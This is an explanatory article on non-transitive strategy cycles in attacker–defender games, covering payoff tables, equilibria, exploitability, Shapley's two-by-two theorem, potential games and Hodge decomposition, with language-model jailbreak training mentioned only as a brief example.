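# Non-transitive strategy cycles in attacker–defender games

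## What does it mean for attacks and defences to form a cycle?

An attacker–defender game is a contest between two sides with opposite aims and different means. One side chooses an attack, the other a defence, and the result depends on both choices. An intruder picks a route into a computer network while its administrator decides which connections to watch. A footballer taking a penalty picks a side of the goal while the goalkeeper picks a side to dive to. An attacker searches for a prompt that makes a language model misbehave while the developers train the model to refuse. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, represents each of these games as a table of results.

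In some attacker–defender games, one defence is better than the others whatever the attacker does. In others, every defence stops only some attacks, every attack defeats only some defences, and neither side has a best choice. The relation "beats" is then non-transitive, so A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. If each side keeps switching to a strategy that beats the other's current one, both can end up back at the strategies they started with.

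### Payoff tables, equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar case. The payoff table here shows the result for the player who chooses the row, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player's results are the same numbers with the sign reversed, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains whatever the other loses. The exact sizes of these numbers matter less than how each player ranks the options. Biggar and Shames (2022) point out in *The graph structure of two-player games* that paying the winner two dollars instead of one hardly makes it a different game, since each player still ranks the options in the same order against any given choice by the other.

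A single row or column is a pure strategy. The best response to a strategy is whatever does best against it, so paper is the best response to rock. If two pure strategies are best responses to each other, they form a pure equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, because for any pair of choices, at least one player would rather have chosen something else. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) defines a cycle in a game of this kind as a list of strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Rock, paper, scissors is a cycle of length three.

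Players can also choose at random, with fixed probabilities. This is a mixed strategy, and a player who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally breaks even on average against anybody. If both do so, neither can gain by changing alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) credits with launching game theory, guarantees something like this for every finite zero-sum table. Let A(x, y) be the row player's average payoff when the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y. Then there are strategies x\* and y\* and a number v, the value of the game, such that

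A(x, y\*) ≤ v ≤ A(x\*, y) for every x and y.

The row player can secure v on average, and the column player can prevent anything more.

People seem to play this way when enough is at stake. The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta modelled the penalty kick as a two-by-two game, in which the kicker and goalkeeper each choose the kicker's natural side or the other, and found that 1,417 kicks from 1995 to 2000 fitted a mixed equilibrium. *Game Plan* (2020) repeated the analysis on 12,399 kicks, with the kicker's scoring rate as the payoff. Its results agreed with the earlier ones, according to the survey in *Stop Guessing* (2025), though the recommended mixture depends on the players' styles.

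Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as the payoff of a best response to the strategy, minus what the opponent would get at equilibrium. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every time and the value of the game is 0. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each has an exploitability of ¼, because paper wins half its games and loses a quarter. The equal mixture has an exploitability of 0. In large games nobody can compute exploitability exactly. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) gives the example of two-player no-limit poker, which has roughly 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Researchers can instead train a new opponent against the fixed strategy and measure its winnings. This gives a lower bound, because training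 may miss the best response.

### What changes when the roles differ

Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric. Both players choose from the same list, and if they swap places the payoffs change sign. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) writes this condition on the payoff matrix as A = −Aᵀ. Because of this symmetry, we can draw the cycle as three strategies with arrows between them. We can't draw an attacker–defender game this way, because attacks are played only against defences. Saying that one attack beats another can only mean that it does better against some particular defence.

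A cycle therefore has to alternate between the two sides: a defence, an attack that gets through it, a defence that stops that attack, and so on back to the start. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) draws this as a graph with one node for each cell of the table, where a cell pairs an attack with a defence. The attacker chooses between cells in the same column, so an arrow between two of them points to the one the attacker prefers. An arrow between two cells in the same row points to the one the defender prefers. A closed path of arrows on which the two sides take turns is a cycle of improving replies, and a cell with no arrow leading out is a pure equilibrium.

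The shortest possible cycle occurs in Matching Pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Its graph, as *What preferences can* (2026) also notes, consists of four cells joined in a single directed loop. An attacker and a defender produce the same pattern when there are two attacks and two defences, and each attack beats a different defence. A general test for whether a larger table contains a cycle builds on this small one.

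An improving reply only has to do better than the strategy it replaces, while a best response does at least as well as every alternative. When each side has two strategies, these are equivalent. Biggar and Shames stress that they can differ in larger tables.

### A table that goes round

Take three attacks and three defences, and let each entry be the percentage of attempts that succeed.

| | d1 | d2 | d3 |
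|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| a2 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| a3 | 50 | 10 | 90 |

The attacker wants high entries and the defender low ones. (The two sides' success rates add up to 100, not 0, but counting the defender's payoff as minus the attacker's success rate makes the game zero-sum without changing either side's preferences.) In a procedure known as alternating best responses, each side in turn chooses its best response while the other side's choice stays fixed. The best attack against d1 is a1, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The best defence against a1 is d3, which cuts that rate to 10 per cent. The attacker answers d3 with a3, the defender answers a3 with d2, the attacker answers d2 with a2, and the defender answers a2 with d1.

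| Who moves | New strategy | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | a1 | 10 | 90 |
| Defender | d3 | 90 | 10 |
| Attacker | a3 | 10 | 90 |
| Defender | d2 | 90 | 10 |
| Attacker | a2 | 10 | 90 |
| Defender | d1 | 90 | 10 |

(The 10 in the first line belongs to a2, the attack that d1 had just shut out on the previous lap.)

Each move looks like a large improvement to the side that makes it, because it shifts the success rate by 80 points in that side's favour. The two sides can keep making such moves indefinitely. Yet every row and column of the table averages 50, so no strategy in the cycle is better overall than the one it replaced. The defender's gains against one attack are offset by losses against others. For example, a1 succeeds 10 per cent of the time under d3, but its success rate rises to 50 per cent when the defender switches to d2 to counter a3,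 and returns to 90 per cent when the defender switches to d1 to counter a2.

Exploitability, a single number, leads to the same conclusion. The value of this game is 50, and a fresh attacker trained against any one of the three defences reaches 90, so each defence has an exploitability of 40 points, as does each attack. For games whose payoffs add up to a constant, the library *OpenSpiel* (2019) adds what each side could earn by a best response to the other, subtracts the constant, and halves the result. Here that is (90 + 90 − 100) / 2 = 40 for every cell of the table, so exploitability stays the same throughout the cycle. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain that such cases violate the assumption that a newcomer able to beat the latest opponent will also beat the earlier ones.

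A defender can reduce exploitability by mixing defences. If the defender chooses between d1 and d2 with equal probability, the three attacks succeed 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, which halves the exploitability to 20 percentage points. When the defender mixes all three defences equally, every attack succeeds half the time, and when the attacker also mixes equally, every defence does equally well. This pair of mixtures is the only equilibrium.

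The benefit of randomising depends on what the attacker can see. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) studies a defender who cannot monitor a whole network and so draws a random set of connections to monitor before each interaction. The attacker may know the odds, but if the attacker also learns the outcome of the draw before choosing a route, the defender does no better than with the best fixed arrangement. In the table above, an attacker who sees each draw succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the same rate as if the defender had not randomised.

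### A table that stops

Compare a table with the same layout and different numbers.

| | d1 | d2 | d3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| a2 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| a3 | 40 | 15 | 5 |

Here d3 has the lowest entry in every row, so it is the best defence against every attack. If the defender starts again from d1, the attacker replies with a1 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The defender then switches to d3, which lowers the rate to 30 per cent. The attacker's best response to d3 is still a1, so neither player has a reason to change, and the process ends at a pure equilibrium with a value of 30. This time the defender made real progress, since exploitability is 60 points for d1, 30 for d2 and 0 for d3.

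### Letting each player take both roles

Much of the research on cycles concerns symmetric games, and a device called symmetrisation carries its ideas over to contests with two roles. Each player picks an attack and a defence, the two play once in each role, and the score is the difference. A player with attack a and defence d, facing one with a′ and d′, gets

A(a, d′) − A(a′, d).

Czarnecki and colleagues treat turn-based board games this way. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which a fair random draw assigns the roles, so the average score is half as large.

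Symmetrising the game in the first table produces rock-paper-scissors again. The player who holds a1 and d1 beats the one who holds a2 and d2, because a1 gets through d2 50 per cent of the time and a2 gets through d1 only 10 per cent of the time. (a2, d2) beats (a3, d3), and (a3, d3) beats (a1, d1), by the same margin of 40 percentage points. Any cycle of attacks and defences remains a cycle after symmetrisation. If an attacker does better against d by switching from a to a′, then the combined player (a′, d) beats (a, d) by exactly the amount gained. The same argument applies to a new defence.

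The converse is false, so a loop among agents that play both sides does not establish a loop between attacks and defences. In the second table, a1 is the best attack against every defence and d3 is the best defence against every attack. Yet (a1, d1) beats (a2, d2) by 60 to 50, (a2, d2) beats (a3, d3) by 25 to 15, and (a3, d3) beats (a1, d1) by 40 to 30. This loop arises because the first player combines the best attack with the worst defence, while the third combines the worst attack with the best defence. A player with a1 and d3 beats all three.

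Symmetrisation also makes the game larger. Three attacks and three defences make nine combined players and a table of 81 cells. Tuyls and colleagues consider this natural for chess, where a good player should know how to play both colours, but needlessly cumbersome for many other games. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude games with unlike roles from their theory. Their example is the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real data. They say that putting the weights of one into the other would be meaningless. Symmetrisation does not require this, since a combined player is only a pair of networks treated as one player, but its "strength" then describes the pair rather than either network alone.

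### Which table does a contest resemble?

Few real games are purely of one kind or the other, and Czarnecki and colleagues conjecture that games of skill mix the two in a shape like a spinning top. A few rounds of play may not show whether a given contest is closer to the first table or the second, since both examples open with the same moves: d1, then a1 with 90 per cent success, then d3. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a strategy which looks inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full. A defender who has just found d3 and watched the attacks fail may likewise have seen only part of a cycle. Whether the contest resembles the first table depends on whether some attack, like that table's a3, beats d3 and can be stopped only by a different defence.

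## Which tables of attacks and defences contain a cycle?

A complete payoff table is enough to check whether improving replies can loop, and each step of the check involves at most two attacks and two defences. The check is easiest to follow when every entry is a win or a loss.

### Wins and losses

A table that records whether each attack beats each defence is nested if, for any two attacks, one beats every defence that the other beats. In password guessing, for example, the attacks are lists of guesses and the defences are passwords. An attacker who tries the million most common passwords breaks every password that an attacker who tries only the first thousand would break. But if one attacker tries dictionary words and another tries dates of birth, the table is not nested, because each breaks some passwords that the other misses.

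Improving replies can cycle exactly when the table is not nested. Suppose first that it is nested. The attacker gains by switching from a to a′ against a defence d only if a fails against d and a′ succeeds. So B(a′) contains d and B(a) does not. Since the table is nested, one of these sets contains the other, so B(a′) must contain all of B(a). The set of beaten defences therefore grows at every attacker move, and it stays the same at every defender move because the attack does not change. A cycle would have to return the attacker to an earlier attack, which is impossible because every earlier attack beats fewer defences than the current one.

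If the table is not nested, there are two attacks, a and a′, and two defences, d and d′, such that a beats d but not d′, and a′ beats d′ but not d.

| | d | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| a′ | 0 | 1 |

This is a matching-pennies block, named after the coin game, and its four improving replies form a loop.

In a nested table, attacks and defences can be ranked on one scale. Let the strength s(a) of an attack be the number of defences it beats, and the strength t(d) of a defence be the highest s among the attacks it stops, or 0 if it stops none. Then a beats d exactly when s(a) > t(d). To improve, the attacker must switch to an attack stronger than the current defence, and the defender must switch to a defence at least as strong as the current attack, so the attacker can make at most as many improving replies as there are defences. If the strongest attack fails against some defence, every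 other attack fails against it too, so it is a universal defence, one that stops every attack in the table. Otherwise the strongest attack beats every defence. The table has a pure equilibrium in both cases.

One pair of attacks with separate specialities is enough to violate the condition, and adding a universal defence does not restore it. If we add a column of zeros to the block above, the defender has a perfect defence, but d′ stops a just as well. A defender responding only to a therefore has no reason to prefer the universal defence, and both sides can still follow the cycle.

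### Success rates

Most contests have graded results, such as the percentage of attempts that succeed. Any block of two attacks and two defences can then take the following form.

| | d1 | d2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | m + r + c + e | m + r − c − e |
| a2 | m − r + c − e | m − r − c + e |

Here m is the mean of the four entries. The attack effect r is half the gap between the averages of the two attacks, and the defence effect c is half the gap between the averages of the two defences. The interaction e is half the gap between the averages of the two diagonals, so it measures how far the success of an attack depends on which defence it meets. Any four numbers fit this form in exactly one way. (A similar split exists for whole tables.)

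Switching from a2 to a1 changes the attacker's success rate by 2(r + e) against d1 and by 2(r − e) against d2. The better attack depends on the defence only if these changes have opposite signs. Their product is 4(r² − e²), which is negative exactly when |e| > |r|. By the same calculation, the better defence depends on the attack exactly when |e| > |c|.

If either condition fails, one side has a strategy that is at least as good as its alternative whatever the other side does. That side never has a reason to switch away from it, so no loop can form. If both conditions hold and e is positive, the attacker prefers a1 against d1 and a2 against d2, while the defender prefers d2 against a1 and d1 against a2. These four preferences form a loop, which runs in the opposite direction if e is negative. The block therefore contains a loop exactly when |e| exceeds both |r| and |c|.

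In the table that cycled, the block for a1 and a2 against d1 and d2 has entries 90 and 50 in the first row and 10 and 90 in the second. This gives m = 60, r = 10, c = −10 and e = 30, so the block loops. In the table that stopped, the same block has 90 and 60 in the first row and 50 and 40 in the second. This gives m = 60, r = 15, c = 10 and e = 5, so it does not loop. The success of each attack still depends somewhat on the defence, but not enough to change which attack is better.

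*More on discrete convexity* (2023) gives an equivalent test that uses only the order of the entries. A two-by-two table has no saddle point exactly when both entries on one diagonal are larger than both entries on the other. The answer therefore doesn't depend on the scale. For example, replacing success rates with their logarithms changes r, c and e, but not whether a block loops.

In a purely additive table, every entry is a constant plus one number for the attack and one for the defence, so e is 0 in every block. The attack with the highest number is best against every defence, and the defence with the lowest number is best against every attack, so each side can reach its best strategy in at most one move. The same strategies remain best when the success rate is any increasing function of the sum, such as a formula that converts the difference between two ratings into a probability of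 winning. Such a table can have some interaction when measured in percentages, but it still contains no loop.

### From small blocks to whole tables

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that if every two-by-two block of a zero-sum table has a saddle point, or pure equilibrium, the whole table has one. A larger zero-sum table without a pure equilibrium must therefore contain a loop of replies within at least one of its two-by-two blocks.

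His proof first shows that some defence holds every attack to v or less, where v is the value of the game. Choose the defence d with the fewest entries above v in its column, and suppose one of those entries is against attack a. Since a cannot secure more than v, some other defence d′ holds a to v or less. The column of d′ has at least as many entries above v as the column of d, but it has none in row a, where d has one. So some other attack a′ exceeds v against d′ but not against d. These two attacks and two defences form a block without a saddle point, which contradicts the assumption, so d must hold every attack to v or less. The same argument with the roles reversed gives an attack that gets at least v against every defence. The cell where this attack meets d is a saddle point.

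The theorem implies that every table without a pure equilibrium contains a matching-pennies block. In rock-paper-scissors, we get one by allowing one player only rock and paper, and the other only paper and scissors. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) shows that a symmetric zero-sum game lacks a pure equilibrium only if it is a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors, in which every strategy loses to some other. No symmetric game with just two strategies can have this form, so allowing both players the same two moves in rock-paper-scissors would not produce the block.

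Even when the table has a pure equilibrium, a case Shapley's theorem doesn't cover, a cycle can't exist without such a block. We can see why by shortening the cycle. Take a cycle with more than two attacks, and let h be the lowest success rate reached immediately after an attacker move. Suppose the attacker reaches h by switching from a⁻ to a against defence d, and the defender then switches to d⁺. The entries for a⁻ against d and for a against d⁺ are both below h, because the attacker's switch raised the success rate to h and the defender's switch then lowers it.

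The entry for a⁻ against d⁺ completes a two-by-two block. If it is h or more, both entries on one diagonal exceed both on the other, and the block is a matching-pennies block. If it is below h, the two sides can skip a and d: the defender moves to d⁺ while the attacker is playing a⁻, and the attacker replies with the attack that follows a in the original cycle. Both moves are improvements, since every rate the attacker reaches in the cycle is at least h. Each skip shortens the cycle, so repeating this step eventually produces a matching-pennies block, because a cycle with only two attacks and two defences is itself such a block. In the earlier three-by-three example, a single skip leaves a2 and a3 against d2 and d3, where a2 has entries 90 and 50 and a3 has entries 10 and 90.

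We can therefore find out whether a zero-sum table contains any cycle of improving replies by checking only its two-by-two blocks. A table with 100 attacks and 100 defences has about 24.5 million of these blocks, which a computer can check quickly. Measuring the table's 10,000 entries will usually take far more work.

Shapley also showed that a table without such blocks always has a detached row or column, his term for a strategy whose best result is no better than the worst result of some alternative. In the earlier table that stopped, d1 is detached because it concedes at least 40 per cent to every attack, while d3 never concedes more than 30. Once we delete the detached strategy, the smaller table has no matching-pennies block either, so it also has a detached strategy.

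All this depends on the two sides having opposite interests. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017) describes a later strengthening of Shapley's result: any zero-sum table without a saddle point can be reduced to a two-by-two block by deleting one row or column at a time, without a saddle point ever appearing. In games that are not zero-sum, some tables of every size have no equilibrium but gain one if we delete any row or column. A developer who wants to stop attacks and avoid refusing harmless requests may be in such a game, and a search of two-by-two blocks could then miss why it has no equilibrium.

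Yamamori and Takahashi (2002), in *The pure Nash equilibrium property and the quasi-acyclic condition*, prove that if every smaller table inside a two-player game has a pure equilibrium, best replies lead to a pure equilibrium from any starting point. Kukushkin (2007), in *Shapley's "2 by 2" theorem for game forms*, starts with a table of outcomes and leaves the players' preferences open. If every two-by-two part of the table has an equilibrium whatever those preferences are, improving replies cannot loop in any game built on the table.

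### Potential games

In 1996 Shapley and Dov Monderer described the absence of loops more generally, using the idea of a potential game. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) state the broad version of the definition in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*. A game has a potential if we can give every cell a number that rises whenever either player makes an improving switch. A loop would require the number to keep rising and yet return to its starting value, so potential games have no loops. Conversely, if a finite game has no loops, we can list its cells so that every improving switch leads further down the list, and each cell's position in the list serves as its potential.

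For a nested table, the sum s(a) + t(d) is a potential, because every improving reply strengthens either the attack or the defence without weakening the other. In an additive table, the attack's number minus the defence's number is an exact potential, meaning that it rises by exactly the amount the mover gains. Only additive zero-sum tables have an exact potential. When the two sides go once round a two-by-two block, the movers' gains and losses add up to 8e, but with an exact potential they would have to add up to zero, since the potential returns to its starting value. In the block with e = 30, the four gains are 80, 40, 40 and 80, for a total of 240.

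Attackers and defenders have opposed interests, unlike the players in standard potential games, who want the same thing. Biggar and Shames call zero-sum games the reflections of potential games, because reversing one player's payoffs produces a game of common interest. A game can still be both zero-sum and potential in terms of the order of preferences, and Biggar and Shames prove that it must then be dominance-solvable, meaning that repeatedly deleting inferior strategies leaves a single cell. An attacker–defender contest without cycles is of this type, so each side could in principle find its equilibrium strategy by elimination, without playing a round.

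### An equilibrium that play never reaches

If a finite game's table has no pure equilibrium, alternating best responses must loop. A player who has just moved cannot gain by moving again, so if the opponent cannot gain by moving either, the cell is a pure equilibrium. Without such a cell the procedure never stops, and since there are finitely many strategies, one of them must eventually come up again. From then on the same moves repeat, provided that each side always breaks ties the same way.

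A table with a pure equilibrium can still contain a loop. The entries in the following zero-sum table are the attacker's payoffs.

| | d1 | d2 | d3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| a2 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| a3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The cell for a3 and d3 is a saddle point. If the defender plays d3, the attacker gets 0 from a3 and −0.5 from any other attack. If the attacker plays a3, the defender concedes 0 with d3 and 0.5 with any other defence. The value of the game is therefore 0, and a3 and d3 each have an exploitability of 0.

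If play starts with d1, the attacker's best response is a1, which gets 1, while a3 would get only 0.5. The defender's best response to a1 is d2, which holds it to −1, while d3 would hold it only to −0.5. The attacker answers d2 with a2, the defender answers a2 with d1, and the cycle repeats for ever without either side choosing a3 or d3. Choosing d3 would end the contest, but it is only the second-best response to both a1 and a2, so a defender who always takes the best response to the latest attack never chooses it. Training a classifier against an adversary can cycle in the same way even when a robust classifier exists.

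Players can escape the cycle if they sometimes choose a reply that improves their payoff but isn't the best one. If the defender answers a1 with d3, which is still better than d1, the attacker's best response is a3, and they reach the equilibrium. The attacker can also escape by answering d2 with a3 instead of a2. Biggar and Shames proved that improving replies in a zero-sum game can always lead to the same final set of cells, wherever they start. In a table without ties, a pure equilibrium is that entire set, so some path of improving replies leads to it from every cell, although the players will not necessarily take that path.

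The players also don't need to play to find the saddle point. *An Optimal Randomized Algorithm for Finding the Saddlepoint* (Dallant, Haagensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method based on random sampling that finds a strict saddle point, one without ties in its row or column, in time proportional to the number of strategies. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it examines only a small part of the million entries. However, the method needs a list of all the strategies, and trained attackers and defenders are usually trying to discover new ones.

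Similarly, games such as chess, where players move in turn and see everything that has happened, always have a pure equilibrium. The game theorist Milchtaich notes that from any starting point in such a game, some sequence of improving strategy changes leads to an equilibrium, but a player who always makes the best available improvement may still cycle.

### Loops in random tables

Filling tables with random numbers gives a baseline for how common these cycles are. In a two-by-two table with four different entries, the two largest are equally likely to occupy any of the six possible pairs of cells. Two of those pairs are diagonals, so a random table has a one-in-three chance of being a matching-pennies block.

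Alan Goldman found in 1957 that the expected number of pure equilibria in a random zero-sum table with n strategies on each side is (n!)² / (2n − 1)!. A table without ties has at most one pure equilibrium, so this is also the probability that it has one.

| Strategies on each side | Chance of a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | about 1 in 9,000 |

With ten strategies a side, alternating best responses are therefore almost certain to loop. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) study what these loops look like in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*. They draw an arrow from every strategy to the opponent's best response to it. Each strategy has exactly one outgoing arrow, so play that follows the arrows always ends in a loop. A pure equilibrium is a loop of two strategies that point to each other.

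Karelas and colleagues show that in a large random zero-sum table with n strategies a side, the expected number of loops is close to ½ log n and the longest loop has length of order √n. For n = 1,000, the formula gives between three and four loops. For any fixed ℓ of 2 or more, the number of loops that use exactly ℓ attacks and ℓ defences approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1/ℓ, so the chance of at least one four-move loop (ℓ = 2) is about 39 per cent. Loops of best responses are quite rare compared with matching-pennies blocks, which on average make up a third of the 2,025 two-by-two blocks in a table with ten strategies a side.

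Zero-sum tables have almost as many loops as tables in which the two players' payoffs are independent, but almost no pure equilibria. For independent payoffs, Karelas and colleagues find the same ½ log n and the same distribution of longer loops. These games have one pure equilibrium on average, and about 63 per cent of large ones have at least one. If the two players share the same payoffs, there are no loops longer than two, and about n/2 pure equilibria.

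In games with independent payoffs, players often miss an equilibrium that exists. Heinrich and colleagues prove that when each side has a large number of strategies, m, alternating best responses reach a pure equilibrium with a probability of about √(π/m). For m = 100 this is 18 per cent, although 63 per cent of games have a pure equilibrium. With two players, it makes no difference whether they take strict turns or move in random order. Wiese and Heinrich (2020), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, apply a stricter test, which a game passes only if play reaches an equilibrium from every starting point. They find that the proportion of random games that pass falls to zero as the number of strategies grows. However, Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2021), whose result Karelas and colleagues summarise, show that players who take any improvement, not necessarily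 the best one, usually find an equilibrium in large random games that have one.

Best-response loops seem to matter even when players learn more slowly than the best-response idealisation assumes. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), also summarised by Karelas and colleagues, simulated several learning rules, including reinforcement learning, on random games. They found that a game's best-response loops predicted whether the rules would converge.

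These figures describe random tables and are not estimates for trained attackers and defenders. In a random table, an attack that does well against one defence is no more likely than any other to do well against the next. Trained attacks usually differ in general strength, because a better search or a larger budget helps against many defences at once. Karelas and colleagues state that their results rely on independent entries, and leave correlated ones to future research.

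The two-by-two criterion gives a rough idea of how much general strength matters. Suppose that r, c and e vary independently across blocks, with normal distributions centred on zero, and that the standard deviations of r and c are k times that of e. The probability that a block loops is then

(2/π) arcsin(1 / (1 + k²)).

The chance that a given pair of attacks and pair of defences forms a loop is one third when k = 1, as in a random table, about 6 per cent when k = 3, and about 0.6 per cent when k = 10. Differences in strength remove most of these loops, but large tables contain very many pairs. At k = 3, a table with 100 strategies a side would still have more than 1.5 million matching-pennies blocks on average, though a sequence of best responses might not reach any of them.

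Training can also have the opposite effect. An attacker that trains against the latest defence tends to do unusually well against it, and a defender that trains against the latest attack tends to be unusually good at stopping it. Both tendencies increase e for the pairs that have met in training. If each side also gets worse against older opponents, the table could contain more loops among successive attacks and defences than their general strength would suggest.

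## How much of a game is cyclic, and how is that measured?

Searching a table's two-by-two blocks shows only whether it contains a loop. To measure how much of the table reflects general strength and how much depends on which two strategies meet, we can split the whole table much as we split a single block into attack, defence and interaction effects. The split is simplest in symmetric games.

### Strength and the remainder

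Let A(i, j) be the average margin by which strategy i beats strategy j, so that A(j, i) = −A(i, j). The strength of i is its average margin over all n strategies, counting the tie against itself:

r(i) = [A(i, 1) + A(i, 2) + … + A(i, n)] / n.

The strength part of the result between i and j is r(i) − r(j), and the cyclic part is the remainder. The cyclic entries in each row add up to zero, so a strategy that does better than its strength predicts against some opponents must do worse against others. This split is the Hodge decomposition, a tool from geometry that *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) applied to rankings. The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their entry-by-entry products add up to zero. Their sums of squares therefore add up to the sum of squares of the whole table, so we can calculate what share of the variation is cyclic.

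The cyclic part is zero exactly when A(i, j) + A(j, k) + A(k, i) = 0 for every three strategies. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues call this sum the curl in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). The cyclic part of the result between i and j is the average curl over all choices of k, so in a complete table the whole cyclic part comes from triples. If some pairs have never met, other inconsistencies can appear only in loops of more than three strategies, and Jiang and colleagues measure these separately. They point out that a ranking can be reliable on a coarse scale and unreliable on a fine one. For example, gourmets' collective preferences may form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all gourmets prefer the second group to the first.

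A cyclic part does not have to produce a cycle. Take three agents with these results:

| Pair | Strength part | Cyclic part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | c | 0.2 + c |
| B over C | 0.2 | c | 0.2 + c |
| C over A | −0.4 | c | −0.4 + c |

The strengths are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, whatever the value of c. If c is positive, A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A only when c exceeds 0.4. If c is negative, the cycle runs the other way and appears when c is below −0.2, because c then has to outweigh the 0.2 gap in each of two matchups instead of the 0.4 gap between A and C.

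| c | Cyclic share of variation | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | none |
| 0.3 | 53% | none |
| 0.5 | 76% | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| −0.25 | 44% | A beats C, C beats B, B beats A |

The agents have a clear ranking at c = 0.3, when more than half of the variation is cyclic, and no ranking at c = −0.25, when the cyclic share is smaller. Singh and Davidov (2024) work through the general form of this case in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. They use "cyclicality" to describe the margins and "intransitivity" to describe who beats whom, and note that cyclicality can exist without intransitivity.

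### The disc game

In the disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues, the strength part is zero. Each agent is a point in a disc, and the result of v against w is

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Agent v's margin against agent w equals the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. Each opponent has a counterpart directly opposite it, at the same distance from the centre, against which the result is reversed, so every agent's average margin across all opponents is zero. Three agents evenly spaced around a circle play rock-paper-scissors, with larger margins the further they are from the centre. The best response to any agent except the one at the centre is the point on the rim a quarter of a turn clockwise from it, so a learner that keeps playing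 the best response to its own latest version moves around the rim and returns to the same point every four steps.

A sample of agents can look transitive even when the game is entirely cyclic. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that a finite set of agents in a disc game is cyclic if the centre of the disc lies inside the polygon around them, and transitive if it lies outside. For example, if three agents sit on the rim at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the first beats the other two and the second beats the third. The cyclic part of their payoff table makes up only 3 per cent of the variation, although the game itself is entirely cyclic. The cyclic share describes a particular set of strategies, so it can change a great deal when somebody adds a new one.

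### Tables of attacks and defences

When the two sides have different roles, we subtract the row and column averages. Let S(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. The interaction part is

e(a, d) = S(a, d) − (average of row a) − (average of column d) + (average of the table).

Balduzzi and colleagues do the same with tables of agents and tasks, where the averages represent an agent's skill and a task's difficulty. In the first section's tables, the interaction part makes up 100 per cent of the variation in the one where the moves kept cycling and 7 per cent in the one where they stopped.

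*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) gives a more general split that applies to any finite game. One component has an exact potential, a second is "harmonic", and a third does not affect players' choices. In a zero-sum table with equal numbers of attacks and defences, the harmonic component is the interaction part. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) turns this split into a score that is 0 exactly when a game is harmonic. Harmonic games almost never have a pure equilibrium. In a zero-sum table that consists only of interaction, for example, every row and column averages zero. A pure equilibrium, or saddle point, would have to be the highest entry in its column, so at least 0, and the lowest in its row, so at most 0. This is possible only if that row and column contain only zeros. If no such row and column exist, alternating best responses must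 loop.

Most tables also contain differences in strength, which can prevent a loop even when the interaction is large. The example below shows a nested table and its interaction part. A 1 in the nested table marks a successful attack.

| | d1 | d2 | d3 | | e: d1 | e: d2 | e: d3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | ⅓ | −⅓ | 0 |
| a2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | 0 | ⅓ | −⅓ |
| a3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | −⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |

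The squared deviations from the table's average add up to 2. Attack strength, defence strength and interaction each contribute ⅔, which is a third of the total. Interaction's share is the same for this kind of staircase at any size. On its own, the interaction part is rock-paper-scissors with the strategies relabelled and the payoffs divided by three, but the full table has no cycle because it is nested.

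A small interaction share doesn't rule out a loop either. Suppose one attack succeeds 55 per cent of the time against d1 and 45 per cent against d2, and a second attack has the reverse rates. All the variation in this table is interaction, and the table contains a loop. Adding a third attack that never works leaves the loop in place but lowers the interaction share to 3 per cent, because most of the variation is now between the useless attack and the other two. A loop requires some interaction, because a purely additive table cannot contain one, but interaction doesn't guarantee a loop, and its overall size doesn't determine whether there is one. The two-by-two criterion from the previous section can identify a loop because it compares interaction with strength among the strategies that would form it.

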